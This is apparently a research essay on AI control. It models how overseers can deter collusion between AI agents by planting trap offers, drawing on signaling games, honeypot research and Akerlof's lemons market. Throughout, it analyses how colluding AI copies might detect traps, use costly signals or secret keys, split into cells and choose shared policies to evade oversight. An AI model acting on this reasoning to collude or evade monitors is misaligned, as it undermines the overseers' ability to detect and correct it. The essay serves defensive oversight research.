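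The estimate of p is uncertain because the sample omits conspiracies that never came out, which biases p upwards, and because Grimes counted whole workforces when far fewer people probably knew the secret, which biases p downwards. The original formula also had a mistake that made the chance of exposure seem to fall as members died. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*, so the chance of exposure by a given date can only rise with time. The results for a constant membership did not change.

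Grimes considers only leaks from inside, but the chance of being caught by a trap can be added to p. An AI that would accept a genuine offer will also accept a trap that looks like one. Suppose a plan needs 20 such AIs, each handles 100 code changes before the plan is ready, and the staff plant a trap in 1 of every 1,000 changes. The chance that none of the 20 meets a trap is 0.999^2000, or 14%. With five members, it is 61%. The rate of traps matters directly here because the members keep handling changes that may contain traps while they wait. They could protect themselves by refusing every offer once they have joined, but they might then turn away messages from their real partners.

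One caught member may not expose everyone. *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models a secret organisation in which sharing information widely increases efficiency but also vulnerability to the police. This vulnerability depends partly on how much the police can learn from a detainee, so the organisation adjusts its structure to their methods. *Assessing the Terrorist Threat* (Volders, 2016) likewise treats membership as a design choice whose advantages are increasingly offset by weaker security.

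AIs could also split into small cells that don't know about each other. If the plan needs all 20 AIs, losing one cell would still stop it, but the overseer would find only a few members. This secrecy may work less well for AIs than for people, because an overseer can often read a caught AI's logs and rerun it from the same starting point to see what it does.

### Copies that share a policy

Members that are copies of one model are likely to make the same choice. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that cannot tell some of their decision points apart, either because they forget what they have already done or because they are teams whose members cannot communicate. Such an agent must give each action the same probability at all of those points. A thousand copies that receive similar notes are in much the same position, so one acceptance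 rate a applies to them all.

Suppose that a developer who catches one copy retrains every copy, which is a natural assumption if the developer thinks the fault lies in the shared model. As an illustration, let each of 1,000 copies receive one offer, and let 1% of the offers be traps. Each genuine offer that a copy accepts adds 1 to a goal that all the copies share, and they keep that gain even if the developer later retrains them.

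If the developer retrains only the copies it catches, and each retraining sets the goal back by 2, accepting every offer gains 990 and loses 20 on average, so traps at this rate do not deter the copies from accepting. If it instead retrains all 1,000 copies after catching one, accepting every offer still gains 990 on average but almost certainly loses 2,000, because the chance that no copy meets a trap is about 0.004%. The shared policy then does better by refusing every offer, even though 99% of them are genuine.

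Whether the copies reach that policy may depend on how they reason. Tewolde and colleagues distinguish the best overall strategy from a weaker solution, the causal decision theory equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agent cannot gain by changing its action at one decision point if it assumes it will follow its old strategy everywhere else. Refusing everything meets this condition, because a copy that accepts alone has an expected gain of 0.99 and an expected loss of 20.

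Accepting every offer is also an equilibrium. If the other 999 copies accept, the developer will almost certainly catch one of them anyway, so one more acceptance adds almost no risk. If the copies change their common acceptance rate in small steps, they will move towards refusing everything from a starting rate below about 30%, and towards accepting everything from a higher one. A low trap share could therefore deter a cautious model but not a reckless one. However, a copy that knows the others will choose as it does has no reason to treat its choice as a lone exception, and can directly compare what happens if all the copies accept with what happens if they all refuse.

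The formula (1 − q)^n holds even though the copies' choices are linked, as long as the overseer decides separately for each offer whether to plant it. It fails if the traps come in batches. For example, if the overseer plants them all in one product in a single week, copies that work elsewhere are not tested.

Overseers can also make use of a shared policy without penalising the AI. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses an overseer that cannot punish an AI or restrict its options, but can run tests that the AI can't distinguish from the real task and make it forget earlier ones. According to the summary in *Friend or Foe* (2025), misaligned AIs either slip up eventually or behave well to avoid detection.

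Suppose, for example, that the overseer runs nine tests and deploys the AI only if it passes them all. An AI that can't remember how many tests it has taken, and misbehaves with probability a each time, has a chance of (1 − a)^9 × a of passing the tests and then misbehaving on the real task. This chance is highest when a is 10%, where it reaches 3.9%. With 99 tests, the highest chance is 0.4%. An AI that remembered how many tests it had taken could behave well until they were over and succeed every time. Chen and colleagues prove for their own model that more tests let the overseer catch or restrain the AI as reliably as it likes, provided the overseer can commit to the testing plan. Without commitment, tests can still expose misaligned AIs, but only if the AI forgets earlier tests.

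### When a small trap rate fails

One decisive opportunity can defeat a trap rate that would stop a long plan. Take the reviewer that sees ten traps for every genuine offer, and suppose that approving a single change would bring it a gain 20 times as large as the penalty. Counting the penalty as 1, accepting is worth

(1/11) × 20 − (10/11) × 1 = 0.91.

The reviewer does better by accepting, even though 91% of the offers are traps. To deter the reviewer, the staff would need more than 20 traps per genuine offer, so they would have to plant traps in more than 1 of every 500 changes.

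The result is the same if the gain is ordinary but the reviewer has little to lose. Herley's scammer is the extreme case. He pursues everybody if he loses nothing by pursuing the wrong people, as with spam, or if a victim is worth an unlimited amount to him.

Genuine offers may also be more common than the overseer thinks. If they appear in 1 of every 100 changes instead of 1 in 10,000, traps planted at the same rate make up only 9% of offers, and a reviewer whose gain equals its penalty should accept. Genuine offers could become this common quickly if a developer releases a new model that is inclined to collude and thousands of copies of it start sending offers.

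Finally, the overseer should count only the traps that the reviewer cannot recognise. If the reviewer can spot 95% of them, the ten traps per genuine offer become one for every two genuine offers, and the share of traps among offers that look sincere drops from 91% to 33%. That share can be zero for a particular kind of offer. If every trap asks the reviewer to ignore a change to the activity log, an offer that proposes copying the model to an outside server is probably genuine.

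## Telling traps from genuine offers: signaling games

A reviewer will rarely have proof that an offer is a trap. More often it will notice a detail that is more common in traps than in genuine offers, like the odd timestamp in the earlier example. But senders can change such details. Staff who learn that odd timestamps give their traps away will fix the timestamps, and a real colluder will look for another way to show it is sincere.

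Game theorists model this contest as a signaling game. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't, called the sender's type. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver reads it, revises its belief about the type and acts. For collusion offers, the type is genuine or trap, the message is the offer with all its details, and the receiver accepts or declines.

The equilibria of such a game fall into three groups:

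- Pooling: both types send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing from it and keeps the belief it started with.
- Separating: the types send different messages, so the receiver knows which type it is dealing with.
- Partly separating: both types sometimes send the same message, but one sends it more often than the other. The message shifts the receiver's belief without making it certain.

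Suppose that sincere notes in the code always opened with a greeting and planted ones never did. The reviewer would accept every offer with a greeting and decline the rest. The staff would catch and deter nobody, however many notes they planted, so an overseer wants its traps to pool with genuine offers. The staff can do this by adding the greeting to planted notes. If real colluders then switch to different wording, the staff can use that too, so a sender can't prove its sincerity with wording that anyone can copy.

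The staff need to know what real offers look like, but they see few of them. Pooling alone is not enough for deterrence, because the share of traps must still exceed the reviewer's break-even value, q*.

The outcome also depends on how the reviewer would react to a kind of message that nobody normally sends. Bayes' rule can't determine what the reviewer should believe after such a message, because it would require dividing zero by zero. If the reviewer would find an unusual note at least as suspicious as a plain one, everybody can keep sending plain notes. If it would take the unusual form as a sign of sincerity, real colluders will adopt that form, and traps written in the plain style will stop working.

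### How much a clue is worth

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds that an offer is a trap are the trap ratio r, the number of traps per genuine offer. When the receiver notices a feature of the offer, it should multiply the old ratio by the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the feature appears in each kind of offer:

new r = old r × (share of traps with the feature ÷ share of genuine offers with it).

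Suppose half of all offers are traps, so the trap ratio r is 1, and a feature appears in 80% of genuine offers and 20% of traps. The likelihood ratio for an offer with the feature is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so its trap ratio is 1/4, which is a trap share of 20%. If the feature is missing, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the trap share rises to 80%.

Whether this changes the decision depends on q*.

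| Break-even trap share (q*) | Receiver that can't see the feature | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| 20% to 50% | Declines | Accepts | Declines |
| 50% to 80% | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |
| Above 80% | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The overseer loses deterrence in the second row, which covers receivers whose penalty is between one and four times their gain. Without the clue, traps would have stopped these receivers from accepting any offer, but with it they accept 80% of genuine offers. In the third row, the clue helps the overseer because receivers that would have accepted every offer now reject the 20% of genuine offers that lack the feature.

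Suppose a receiver's penalty is twice its gain, so that it breaks even at one trap for every two genuine offers. To deter it from accepting offers with the feature, the overseer has to raise the ratio of traps to genuine offers among those offers from 1/4 to 1/2. It could double the number of traps, or keep the same number and put the feature in 40% of them instead of 20%. Both changes have the same effect on offers with the feature, because the receiver's decision depends on this ratio. Adding the feature to existing traps will often take less effort.

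Three independent features, each as informative as this one, would multiply the ratio by 1/64 and cut the trap share from 50% to 1.5%. But clues about planted offers are often not independent. If the staff write all their traps from one careless template, a trap that lacks one of the template's usual faults will probably lack the others too. A receiver that treats three missing faults as three independent pieces of evidence will then be far too confident that the offer is genuine.

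### Honeypots that attackers can sometimes detect

Research on network defense has the most developed models of this problem. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) models a network with a fixed mix of normal computers and honeypots. The defender describes each machine as normal or as a honeypot, truthfully or not. The attacker sees the description but not the machine's true type, and either attacks or withdraws. In the paper's main example, the attacker's payoff is 15 for attacking a normal machine, −22 for attacking a honeypot, and 0 for withdrawing.

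Pawlick and Zhu prove that this game has no separating equilibrium. The defender wants the attacker to hit honeypots and leave normal machines alone, and the attacker wants the reverse. If the descriptions were informative, the attacker would use them, and the defender would do better by swapping them. In the pooling equilibria, the attacker ignores the descriptions and looks only at the share of honeypots. With these payoffs, the attacker breaks even when that share is 15/(15 + 22), or 40.5%, so it attacks every machine if 40% are honeypots and none if 41% are.

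That one percentage point makes a great difference to the defender. The defender earns 5 when the attacker hits a honeypot and 1 for each normal machine left alone, and loses 10 when the attacker breaks into a normal machine. Its average payoff per machine rises from −4 to about 0.6, while the attacker's falls only from 0.2 to 0. Pawlick and Zhu therefore warn about malicious attackers. At 41%, an attacker who attacks anyway loses less than 0.2 per machine on average and lowers the defender's average payoff by more than 4. An overseer that sets its trap share just above q* runs the same risk from an AI that makes small errors or puts some value on doing damage.

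The model then adds a detector for the attacker to use. Honeypots often run on virtual machines, which execute some instructions more slowly than real hardware, so an attacker can time those instructions to guess whether a machine is a honeypot. In the example, the detector raises an alarm for 80% of the machines that the defender has described falsely and 50% of those described truthfully.

The 2015 paper explores such imperfect detectors only through numerical examples. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, solve the general game. When almost all machines are of one kind, the attacker ignores the detector because no alarm could change its decision. When the proportions are in a middle range, pooling is no longer an equilibrium, because the attacker would base its decision on the alarm and the defender would then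 want to change some of its descriptions. Both sides randomise instead. The table applies their formulas to the same attacker payoffs, and its last column adapts the model to collusion offers.

| Alarm rate for false and for true descriptions | Attacker hits everything if honeypots are below | Attacker hits nothing if honeypots are above | Trap share that deters all acceptances, if only traps can be disguised |
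|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 80% and 50% | 30% | 52% | 63% |
| 90% and 30% | 19% | 67% | 83% |

The last two columns differ because a network defender can make honeypots look like normal machines and normal machines look like honeypots. An overseer can only make traps look like genuine offers, because it can't rewrite genuine offers that it doesn't know about. An offer that raises no alarm is therefore better evidence that it is genuine than it would be on the network. With the weaker detector, such an offer has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.5, so the overseer needs 2.5 times as many traps per genuine offer as it would if the receiver had no detector.

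Surprisingly, giving the attacker a detector can help the defender. If 35% of the machines are honeypots, an attacker without a detector attacks every machine, and the defender's average payoff is −4.75. With the weaker detector, the attacker leaves about 38% of the normal machines alone, partly because of false alarms, and the defender's payoff improves to about −3.1. But if half of the machines are honeypots, an attacker without a detector attacks none of them, and giving it one lowers the defender's payoff from 0.5 to about −2.

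The same is true of collusion offers. Suppose a receiver has the attacker's payoffs and the weaker detector. If 35% of offers are traps, the receiver would accept every offer without the detector, but with it declines those that raise an alarm, including half of the genuine ones. If 45% are traps, it would decline every offer without the detector, but with it accepts the half of the genuine offers that raise no alarm. Small flaws in traps therefore help an overseer that can't plant many traps, but harm one that already plants enough to deter collusion.

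Both papers assume that each side knows how accurate the detector is. An overseer will seldom know how well an AI can recognise its traps, and an AI that has never learned whether its guesses were right will not know either. Pawlick and colleagues also base their general claims about who gains from better detectors on numerical experiments and leave the proofs for later work.

### When genuine senders can't choose how they look

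In the models so far, the defender decides how its normal machines appear. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, object that a normal machine's activity depends on its workload. They use activity as the signal. A fixed share γ of the normal machines look active, and the defender can choose, at some cost, only whether its honeypots look active or quiet. This is closer to the overseer's position, since the overseer also controls only how its traps appear.

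Let V be the attacker's gain from an active normal machine and L its loss from an active honeypot. As long as honeypots are scarce, they all look active, and the attacker hits every machine. This lasts until the share of honeypots reaches

p1 = γV/(γV + L).

Suppose that half of the normal machines are active, the gain is 4 and the loss is 6. Then p1 is 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. At p1, 25 of every 100 machines are honeypots, all of them active, and 37.5 of the 75 normal machines are active. An attacker that sees an active machine therefore puts the chance of a honeypot at 25/62.5, or 40%, which equals V/(V + L), the break-even share for a single decision.

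If the overseer gives every trap a feature that only half of genuine offers have, 33 traps per 100 genuine offers are enough to make the receiver hesitate over offers with that feature, whereas the simple rule would require 67. The drawback is that any offer without the feature must be genuine.

Above p1, adding honeypots doesn't make the attacker more suspicious of active machines, because the defender makes only some of the honeypots look active. If they all looked active, the attacker would avoid active machines, and the defender would spend resources on a disguise that attracted nobody. The defender therefore keeps enough honeypots quiet that an active machine has exactly a 40% probability of being a honeypot. For example, when 40% of all machines are honeypots, half of the honeypots look active, which gives 20 active honeypots and 30 active normal machines per 100 machines.

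Xu and colleagues find a second threshold, p2, beyond which quiet machines are also too risky to attack. To illustrate all three ranges with numbers, suppose the attacker gains 2 or loses 3 by attacking a quiet machine. Suppose also that a honeypot earns its owner 5 if it is attacked while active and 2 if it is attacked while quiet, and that looking active reduces the owner's payoff by 1. Then p2 is 40%.

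| Share of honeypots | Honeypots that look active | Attacks on active machines | Attacks on quiet machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | All | Always | Always |
| 25% to 40% | Falls from all to half | 60% of the time | Always |
| Above 40% | Less than half, and falling | 20% of the time | Never |

The attack rate on active machines never falls to zero, however many honeypots the defender adds. If attackers left all active machines alone, the defender would have no reason to make honeypots look active. Active machines would then be safe to attack, and the attacks would start again. This result assumes that the defender does whatever is best with each honeypot at the time. If the defender could commit to keeping every honeypot active, even when none attracted attacks, only slightly more than 25% of machines would need to be honeypots to protect all the active machines, although the quiet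 ones would remain exposed.

The defender's best number of honeypots in this model is always next to one of the two thresholds, because adding honeypots between the thresholds doesn't change how often the attacker strikes. In the numerical example of Xu and colleagues, the best share is about 28% if half of the normal machines are active and about 19% if 85% of them are. At 19% the attacker hits everything, and the defender gives up on deterrence because the honeypots' information about attackers is worth more than the extra protection. An overseer might make a similar choice if it cared more about learning which AIs collude than about preventing a particular deal.

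The paper also shows that both sides can reach the equilibrium by trial and error, each counting the other's past moves and responding to the tally. In the simulation with 28% to 29% honeypots, the attacker's behavior settled after roughly 10,000 rounds. A human or automated attacker may get that much practice, but an AI whose developer retrains it after its first mistake will not.

A fixed γ works well for features that a genuine sender can't control, such as the kind of work it is doing. It works less well for the wording of an offer, because a sender that wants the receiver to believe it will choose its words with the traps in mind.

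### Signals that impostors won't pay for

A sender that can't convince anyone with words alone may try a costly signal. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) compares two honeypot models that differ mainly in whether disguising a machine costs the defender anything. Carroll and Grosu made disguise free and found no separating equilibrium. Çeker and colleagues made it costly and found separating equilibria for some payoffs, because the defender no longer thought it worthwhile to disguise every machine.

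Michael Spence worked out the general idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't change what a worker produces, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who gets 1.5 units ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than the 1 they would get without education. A less productive worker would end up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they take the wage of 1 instead. Only the more productive workers get the education, so employers can use it to tell the two groups apart.

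The education in this example works because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone 0.5 a unit, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing. For a collusion offer, the corresponding condition has two parts:

- the genuine sender's cost of giving the signal is less than what it gains from acceptance
- the overseer's cost of giving the same signal in a trap is more than what it gains from acceptance.

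A signal that is ruinous for genuine senders and cheap for the overseer fails on both counts.

Criminals face this problem whenever they look for partners. According to an article published by the RCMP, Canada's national police, they have no contracts or courts to rely on, and information about reputations spreads poorly among them. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, in *Codes of the underworld* (2009), treats their solutions as signals and divides the book between costly signals and conventional ones that are easy to fake. *Criminal ISO other criminals*, a blog post that quotes from the first chapter, gives examples of signals that prove nothing because they are so easy to send: saying that one is ready to deal and wearing dark glasses.

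A better signal is one that an undercover officer would refuse to give. In an interview that The Society Pages reproduced, Gambetta described online child abuse rings that require new members to contribute new images. Contributing them incriminates the new member, so he is unlikely to be an undercover agent. Milder signals can work in the same way. According to Duck of Minerva's *Book Review*, criminals can find each other by spending time in places that only criminals are likely to think worth visiting.

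Some impostors do manage to give signals that are hard to fake. Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent who wrote that among criminals "everybody is suspicious of everybody else until you prove yourself", spent six years inside the Bonanno mafia family under a false name. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) assumes that would-be impostors differ in how hard they find it to pass as members of another group, and that only those who find it easy enough try. The signal therefore only partly separates impostors from genuine partners. If all genuine partners give it, its likelihood ratio, impostor to genuine, is the share of impostors who also give it. If that share is one in ten, a criminal who started with even odds and then saw the signal would put the chance that he was dealing with an impostor at 1/11, or about 9%.

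### Signals in a staged environment

There seems to be no published analysis of costly signals for an AI whose overseers control what it sees, so this argument is an inference from the general condition. Most of Gambetta's signals work because the act is real. An officer who commits a crime to prove himself must answer to the law, his superiors and a victim. An overseer may be able to show an AI the same act without doing it. If overseers write the AI's files, logs and incoming messages, they can report damage that never happened, and they only have to make it look convincing.

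Handing over evidence against oneself is even less useful as a signal here. A genuine sender that incriminates itself risks punishment, because the receiver might report it to the overseer. The staff can write the same confession without risk, since any report would come back to them. The note in the code is such a confession, so sending it is riskier for a sincere writer than for the staff, which is the opposite of what Spence's condition requires.

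When the overseer can easily imitate a signal, genuine senders have little reason to give it, because it would burden them without persuading the receiver. They would do better to send a plain offer, which traps can match as well. The equilibrium is then pooling, as it is with free messages.

Overseers rarely have such complete control, however. It is much easier to stage an hour of work in a closed test environment than several months in which an agent deals with customers and outside suppliers. Some things an overseer could fake would also mislead other people or disrupt the company's real work, and the overseer may be unwilling to do that for a test. A costly signal can separate genuine offers from traps only if the overseer still bears part of its cost when staging it, and that part exceeds what the overseer gains from the trap. Experiments are needed to find out how often AI agents notice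 that a situation is staged, which affects the likelihood ratio but not this condition.

Even if a signal takes a lot of resources to produce, the overseer doesn't need to include it in many traps. Suppose that only 1 in 100 genuine offers has the signal, and that a receiver gains as much from accepting a genuine offer as it loses from accepting a trap. One trap with the signal for every 100 genuine offers then brings the trap share among offers with the signal to 50%, where the receiver no longer gains on average by accepting them. The other traps can omit the signal, because they only have to match the genuine offers without it.

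## How distrust spreads: collusion as a market for lemons

Traps can also reduce the number of genuine offers. If the staff plant so many notes that reviewers stop accepting offers, a writing AI that wants to collude has less reason to ask and may not. Traps then make up a larger share of the remaining offers, which gives reviewers another reason to decline. The classic analysis of this kind of spiral is about the used-car market.

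### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considered markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, illustrate his argument with three equally common kinds of car.

| Car | Worth to a buyer | Worth to its owner |
|---|---|---|
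| Good | $1,000 | $800 |
| Medium | $500 | $400 |
| Lemon | $0 | $0 |

If buyers could see each car's quality, all the good and medium cars could sell at prices that suited both sides. Since they can't, they will pay at most the average value of the three types, which is $500. The owner of a good car would rather keep it than take $500, so good cars leave the market. The average value of the other two types is $250, which is too little for the owners of medium cars, so they leave as well and only lemons remain.

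The process can stop earlier. If owners valued medium cars at $200 instead of $400, they would accept $250, and medium cars would stay on the market. In Akerlof's own model, it continues until no cars are sold. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. At a price p of up to 2, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than p to them. The average car on sale is therefore worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, owners offer every car, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

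*Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) derives how much buyers must be willing to pay to keep the market from collapsing completely. If quality can fall to zero, they must be willing to pay more than twice the average quality on offer. If even the worst goods have some value, slightly more than the average is enough. Collusion offers have no such minimum value, because accepting a trap leaves the receiver worse off than refusing it.

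### Lemons that the overseer supplies

Collusion offers resemble Akerlof's used-car market, with genuine offers as the good cars and traps as the lemons. A receiver that doubts an offer usually can't ask for a discount, so distrust leads it to accept fewer offers instead of lowering a price. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies Akerlof's argument to networks of AI agents that advertise their abilities to each other. An unreliable agent can freely copy a reliable one's claims, so other agents trust every claim only as much as the average one. A reliable agent then leaves the network if average trust earns it less than it could get elsewhere. The model concerns honest work, but a genuine sender of collusion offers faces the same choice between staying and leaving.

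The lemons arrive for a different reason, however. People sell bad cars to make money, and have no reason to continue once nobody will pay. An overseer plants traps on purpose and can continue even when every receiver declines. The two cases also differ in who wants the collapse. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes all the honest trade that it drives out, as well as what cheated buyers lose. An overseer plants traps because it wants to drive out the trade. (Economists have also designed contracts that create this kind of doubt, by giving each party a secret payoff.)

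*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, by Herley and Florêncio, discusses a proposal to "lemonize" online markets in stolen credit card numbers by adding worthless ones. Suppose that criminals offer 1,000 numbers a day at $1.25 each. A seller pays $1.00 to obtain a number, and a buyer makes $1.50 from it on average. If investigators add 1,000 worthless numbers, the average value falls to $0.75. That is less than a seller's cost, so trade stops. Just over 500 worthless numbers would be enough to bring the average below $1.00.

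Herley and Florêncio add that criminals were already doing this to each other. The markets were full of "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing. They calculate that 80% of the numbers on sale could be fake if buyers insisted on doubling their money, and almost 90% if buyers accepted any profit at all. This is based on a selling price of $3.50 and an assumed yield of $35 from a good number. The calculations are rough, and none of the studies they reviewed had confirmed any sales. Still, the calculations show that a market can survive a very high share of lemons if the good items are valuable enough, as the acceptance rule also implies.

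### What a genuine sender risks

The seller of a card number has to recover what he paid for it. The writing AI uses almost no resources to write its note, but the reviewer may show the note to the staff.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a sender gains 10 if the receiver accepts and loses 30 if the receiver reports it, and that half of the receivers that decline also report. A refusal then costs the sender 15 on average. If receivers accept with probability a, the sender gains by making the offer only if

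10a > 15(1 − a),

or when more than 60% of receivers accept. If every receiver that declined also reported, the sender would need an acceptance rate above 75%. If none did, any chance of acceptance would be enough. The sender therefore has a break-even acceptance rate, just as the receiver has a break-even trap share. Falling acceptance therefore discourages genuine senders but not the overseer, which has nothing to fear from a report.

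If the receiver declines but doesn't report the offer, the sender can try another receiver, which also creates distrust. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) examines sellers who go from buyer to buyer. A buyer doesn't know whether others have already turned the seller down, and bad sellers are more likely to have been turned down. In the paper's example, two buyers who start with a 50% estimate that the seller is good can lower it to 40% once they allow for earlier rejections.

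The same drop can occur with collusion offers. Suppose there are as many traps as genuine offers, and that each receiver independently accepts 80% of the genuine ones and 20% of the traps. If a refused offer is then made to a second receiver, a genuine sender makes 1.2 approaches on average, while the staff use each trap 1.8 times. Traps are then 60% of the offers that receivers see, or 64% if genuine senders are too afraid of a report to try again after a refusal. Receivers that are good at spotting traps thus make offers less trustworthy for other receivers, because the traps they refuse are used again.

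### A tipping point

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how the reactions of senders and receivers combine. Let T be the ratio of traps to potential genuine offers, so T = 0.16 means 16 traps for every 100 genuine offers that senders would make if they felt safe. Receivers differ in their gains and penalties, and their break-even trap shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so a fraction 1 − q of them accept when the trap share is q.

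Genuine senders differ too, and most are cautious. When a fraction a of receivers accept, a fraction a² of genuine senders make an offer. That is 81% when 90% of receivers accept, 25% when half do, and 1% when one in ten does.

Receivers then see a² genuine offers and T traps. The fraction that accept equals the genuine share of these offers, so in equilibrium

a = a²/(T + a²).

One solution is a = 0, where nobody accepts and no genuine sender makes an offer. For any other solution, dividing by a and rearranging gives a² − a + T = 0, so

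a = [1 ± √(1 − 4T)]/2.

With T = 0.16, the square root is 0.6 and the two solutions are 80% and 20%. At 80%, there are 64 genuine offers for every 16 traps, so traps make up 20% of offers, and 80% of receivers accept. At 20%, there are 4 genuine offers for every 16 traps, so traps make up 80% of offers, and 20% of receivers accept.

The 20% solution is a tipping point, because any small departure from it grows. The table starts one percentage point above and below it. In each round, senders and receivers respond to the previous round's acceptance rate.

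| Round | Acceptance when it starts at 19% | Acceptance when it starts at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 21% |
| 2 | 17% | 23% |
| 4 | 14% | 27% |
| 6 | 7% | 37% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 58% |

From 21%, acceptance continues to rise until it settles at 80%. From 19%, it falls to zero.

More traps bring the two solutions closer together. At T = 0.24, acceptance settles at 60% and the tipping point is 40%. At T = 0.25, the two meet at 50%, and above that the only equilibrium is zero acceptance. Raising the number of traps from 24 to 26 per 100 potential genuine offers therefore cuts the acceptance rate from 60% to zero.

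The collapse is sudden because of how senders react. If the fraction of genuine senders who make offers were a instead of a², then a = a/(T + a), which gives a = 1 − T, and each extra trap per 100 potential genuine offers would lower acceptance by one percentage point. The next table compares these two cases with a third, in which senders make offers whatever the acceptance rate, and assumes that acceptance starts high.

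| Traps per 100 potential genuine offers | All genuine senders make offers | A fraction a do | A fraction a² do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86% accept | 84% | 80% |
| 24 | 81% | 76% | 60% |
| 26 | 79% | 74% | 0% |
| 50 | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

If senders are even more cautious, the collapse is earlier and steeper. When the fraction is a³, the collapse comes at about 15 traps per 100, with 67% of receivers still accepting. With less cautious senders, where the fraction is a to the power of 1.5, it takes 39 traps, and acceptance has fallen to 33% by then. Any power above 1 produces a tipping point, because genuine offers fall faster than acceptance as acceptance approaches zero.

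To know which case it is in, an overseer would need to measure how many AIs still make offers when almost none accept them. No one seems to have measured this. An overseer that stopped planting traps once acceptance fell noticeably could stop just short of a collapse. If senders were less cautious, the same overseer could wait for a collapse that never came.

### Why starting trust matters

When there is a tipping point, the same number of traps can have opposite results, depending on how many offers AIs accept at the start. With 16 traps per 100 potential genuine offers, AIs that start out accepting 10% of offers will soon accept almost none, while AIs that start at 30% will end up accepting 80%. If the fraction of senders who make offers equals the acceptance rate, a, the starting rate doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. With the same 16 traps, an acceptance rate of 1% rises to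 6% after one round and to 80% after four.

Preventing trust from returning also takes fewer traps than destroying it. After a collapse, an overseer in the a² case could cut the number of traps from 26 per 100 to 4, and acceptance would stay at zero unless something pushed it above the new tipping point of about 4%. Above that point, it would climb to about 96%.

A few reckless receivers could be enough to start acceptance rising. Suppose 5% of receivers accept every offer and the rest behave as before. With 16 traps per 100, the tipping point then disappears, and acceptance rises to about 82% even if the other receivers start by declining everything. The 5% encourage a few genuine senders to make offers, which lowers the share of offers that are traps and persuades more cautious receivers to accept. But the reckless receivers accept the most traps, so a developer that retrains the AIs it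 catches would remove them first.

For an AI, starting trust depends largely on training. A model may have read that developers plant fake offers, and all its copies will share whatever expectation it formed. A new model may start with a different expectation, so an overseer can't assume that a collapse among one generation of AIs will carry over to the next.

Bad experiences can also make a collapse permanent. In *A Markovian Model Market*, Tilles, Ferreira and colleagues (2009) model buyers who judge a product partly by its real quality and partly by the last thing they bought. If real quality counts for less than a critical share of the judgement, about 32% in their main example, a buyer whose last purchase was of the lowest quality will refuse even the best, so she never buys anything that could change her mind. Eventually this happens to every buyer and trade stops. An AI that declined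 every offer after one trap would likewise never accept an offer that could change its mind.

The spiral may be slow if AIs learn only by trial and error. Wu and colleagues prove that when each player sees only noisy results from its own choices, standard learning algorithms can take exponentially many rounds to discard every choice that such a chain of reasoning rules out. These algorithms are slow because they keep counting good early results in favor of choices that no longer work well. Wu and colleagues' algorithm gradually reduces the weight of old results and finishes far sooner. An AI that can work out in advance how others will react doesn't need these rounds, but it must guess how many traps there are and how cautious the senders will be.

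### What repairs a lemons market

Used cars still sell because markets have ways to restore trust. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, hotel and restaurant chains, and licences for skilled work such as medicine. AIs that want to collude would need substitutes for these.

A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A sender could promise to compensate the receiver if the offer was a trap, but the overseer can write the same promise into a trap. No court would enforce the promise, and after retraining the receiver might no longer want what the sender had promised. The guarantee would have to come from somebody the receiver already trusted and the overseer couldn't impersonate, but it was needed because the receiver had no such sender.

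Brand names work because a disappointed customer can stop buying. This requires an identity that lasts from one deal to the next and that others can't copy. Herley and Florêncio found the card markets weak on this point, because a seller accused of cheating could change his nickname and start again, and an honest seller's record was known only to his own customers. (Online drug markets do better with seller ratings.)

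A model's name could serve as a brand if its copies had a record of keeping their promises and other AIs knew about it. But the staff can put that name on a planted note. The AI could sign its messages with a secret cryptographic key, but it would have to store the key somewhere the staff couldn't read. An AI without a lasting identity can't build a reputation, because no receiver can connect its offer with anything it did before.

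Closing criminal markets and arresting their members has reduced trade only temporarily, according to a talk notice on OxTalks, an Oxford University events site. More recently, police have also attacked reputations in these markets directly, through slander (leaving false feedback) and Sybil operations (using fake identities). *Cooperation and distrust in extra-legal networks* (Sebagh, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2022) discusses both as ways to spread distrust.

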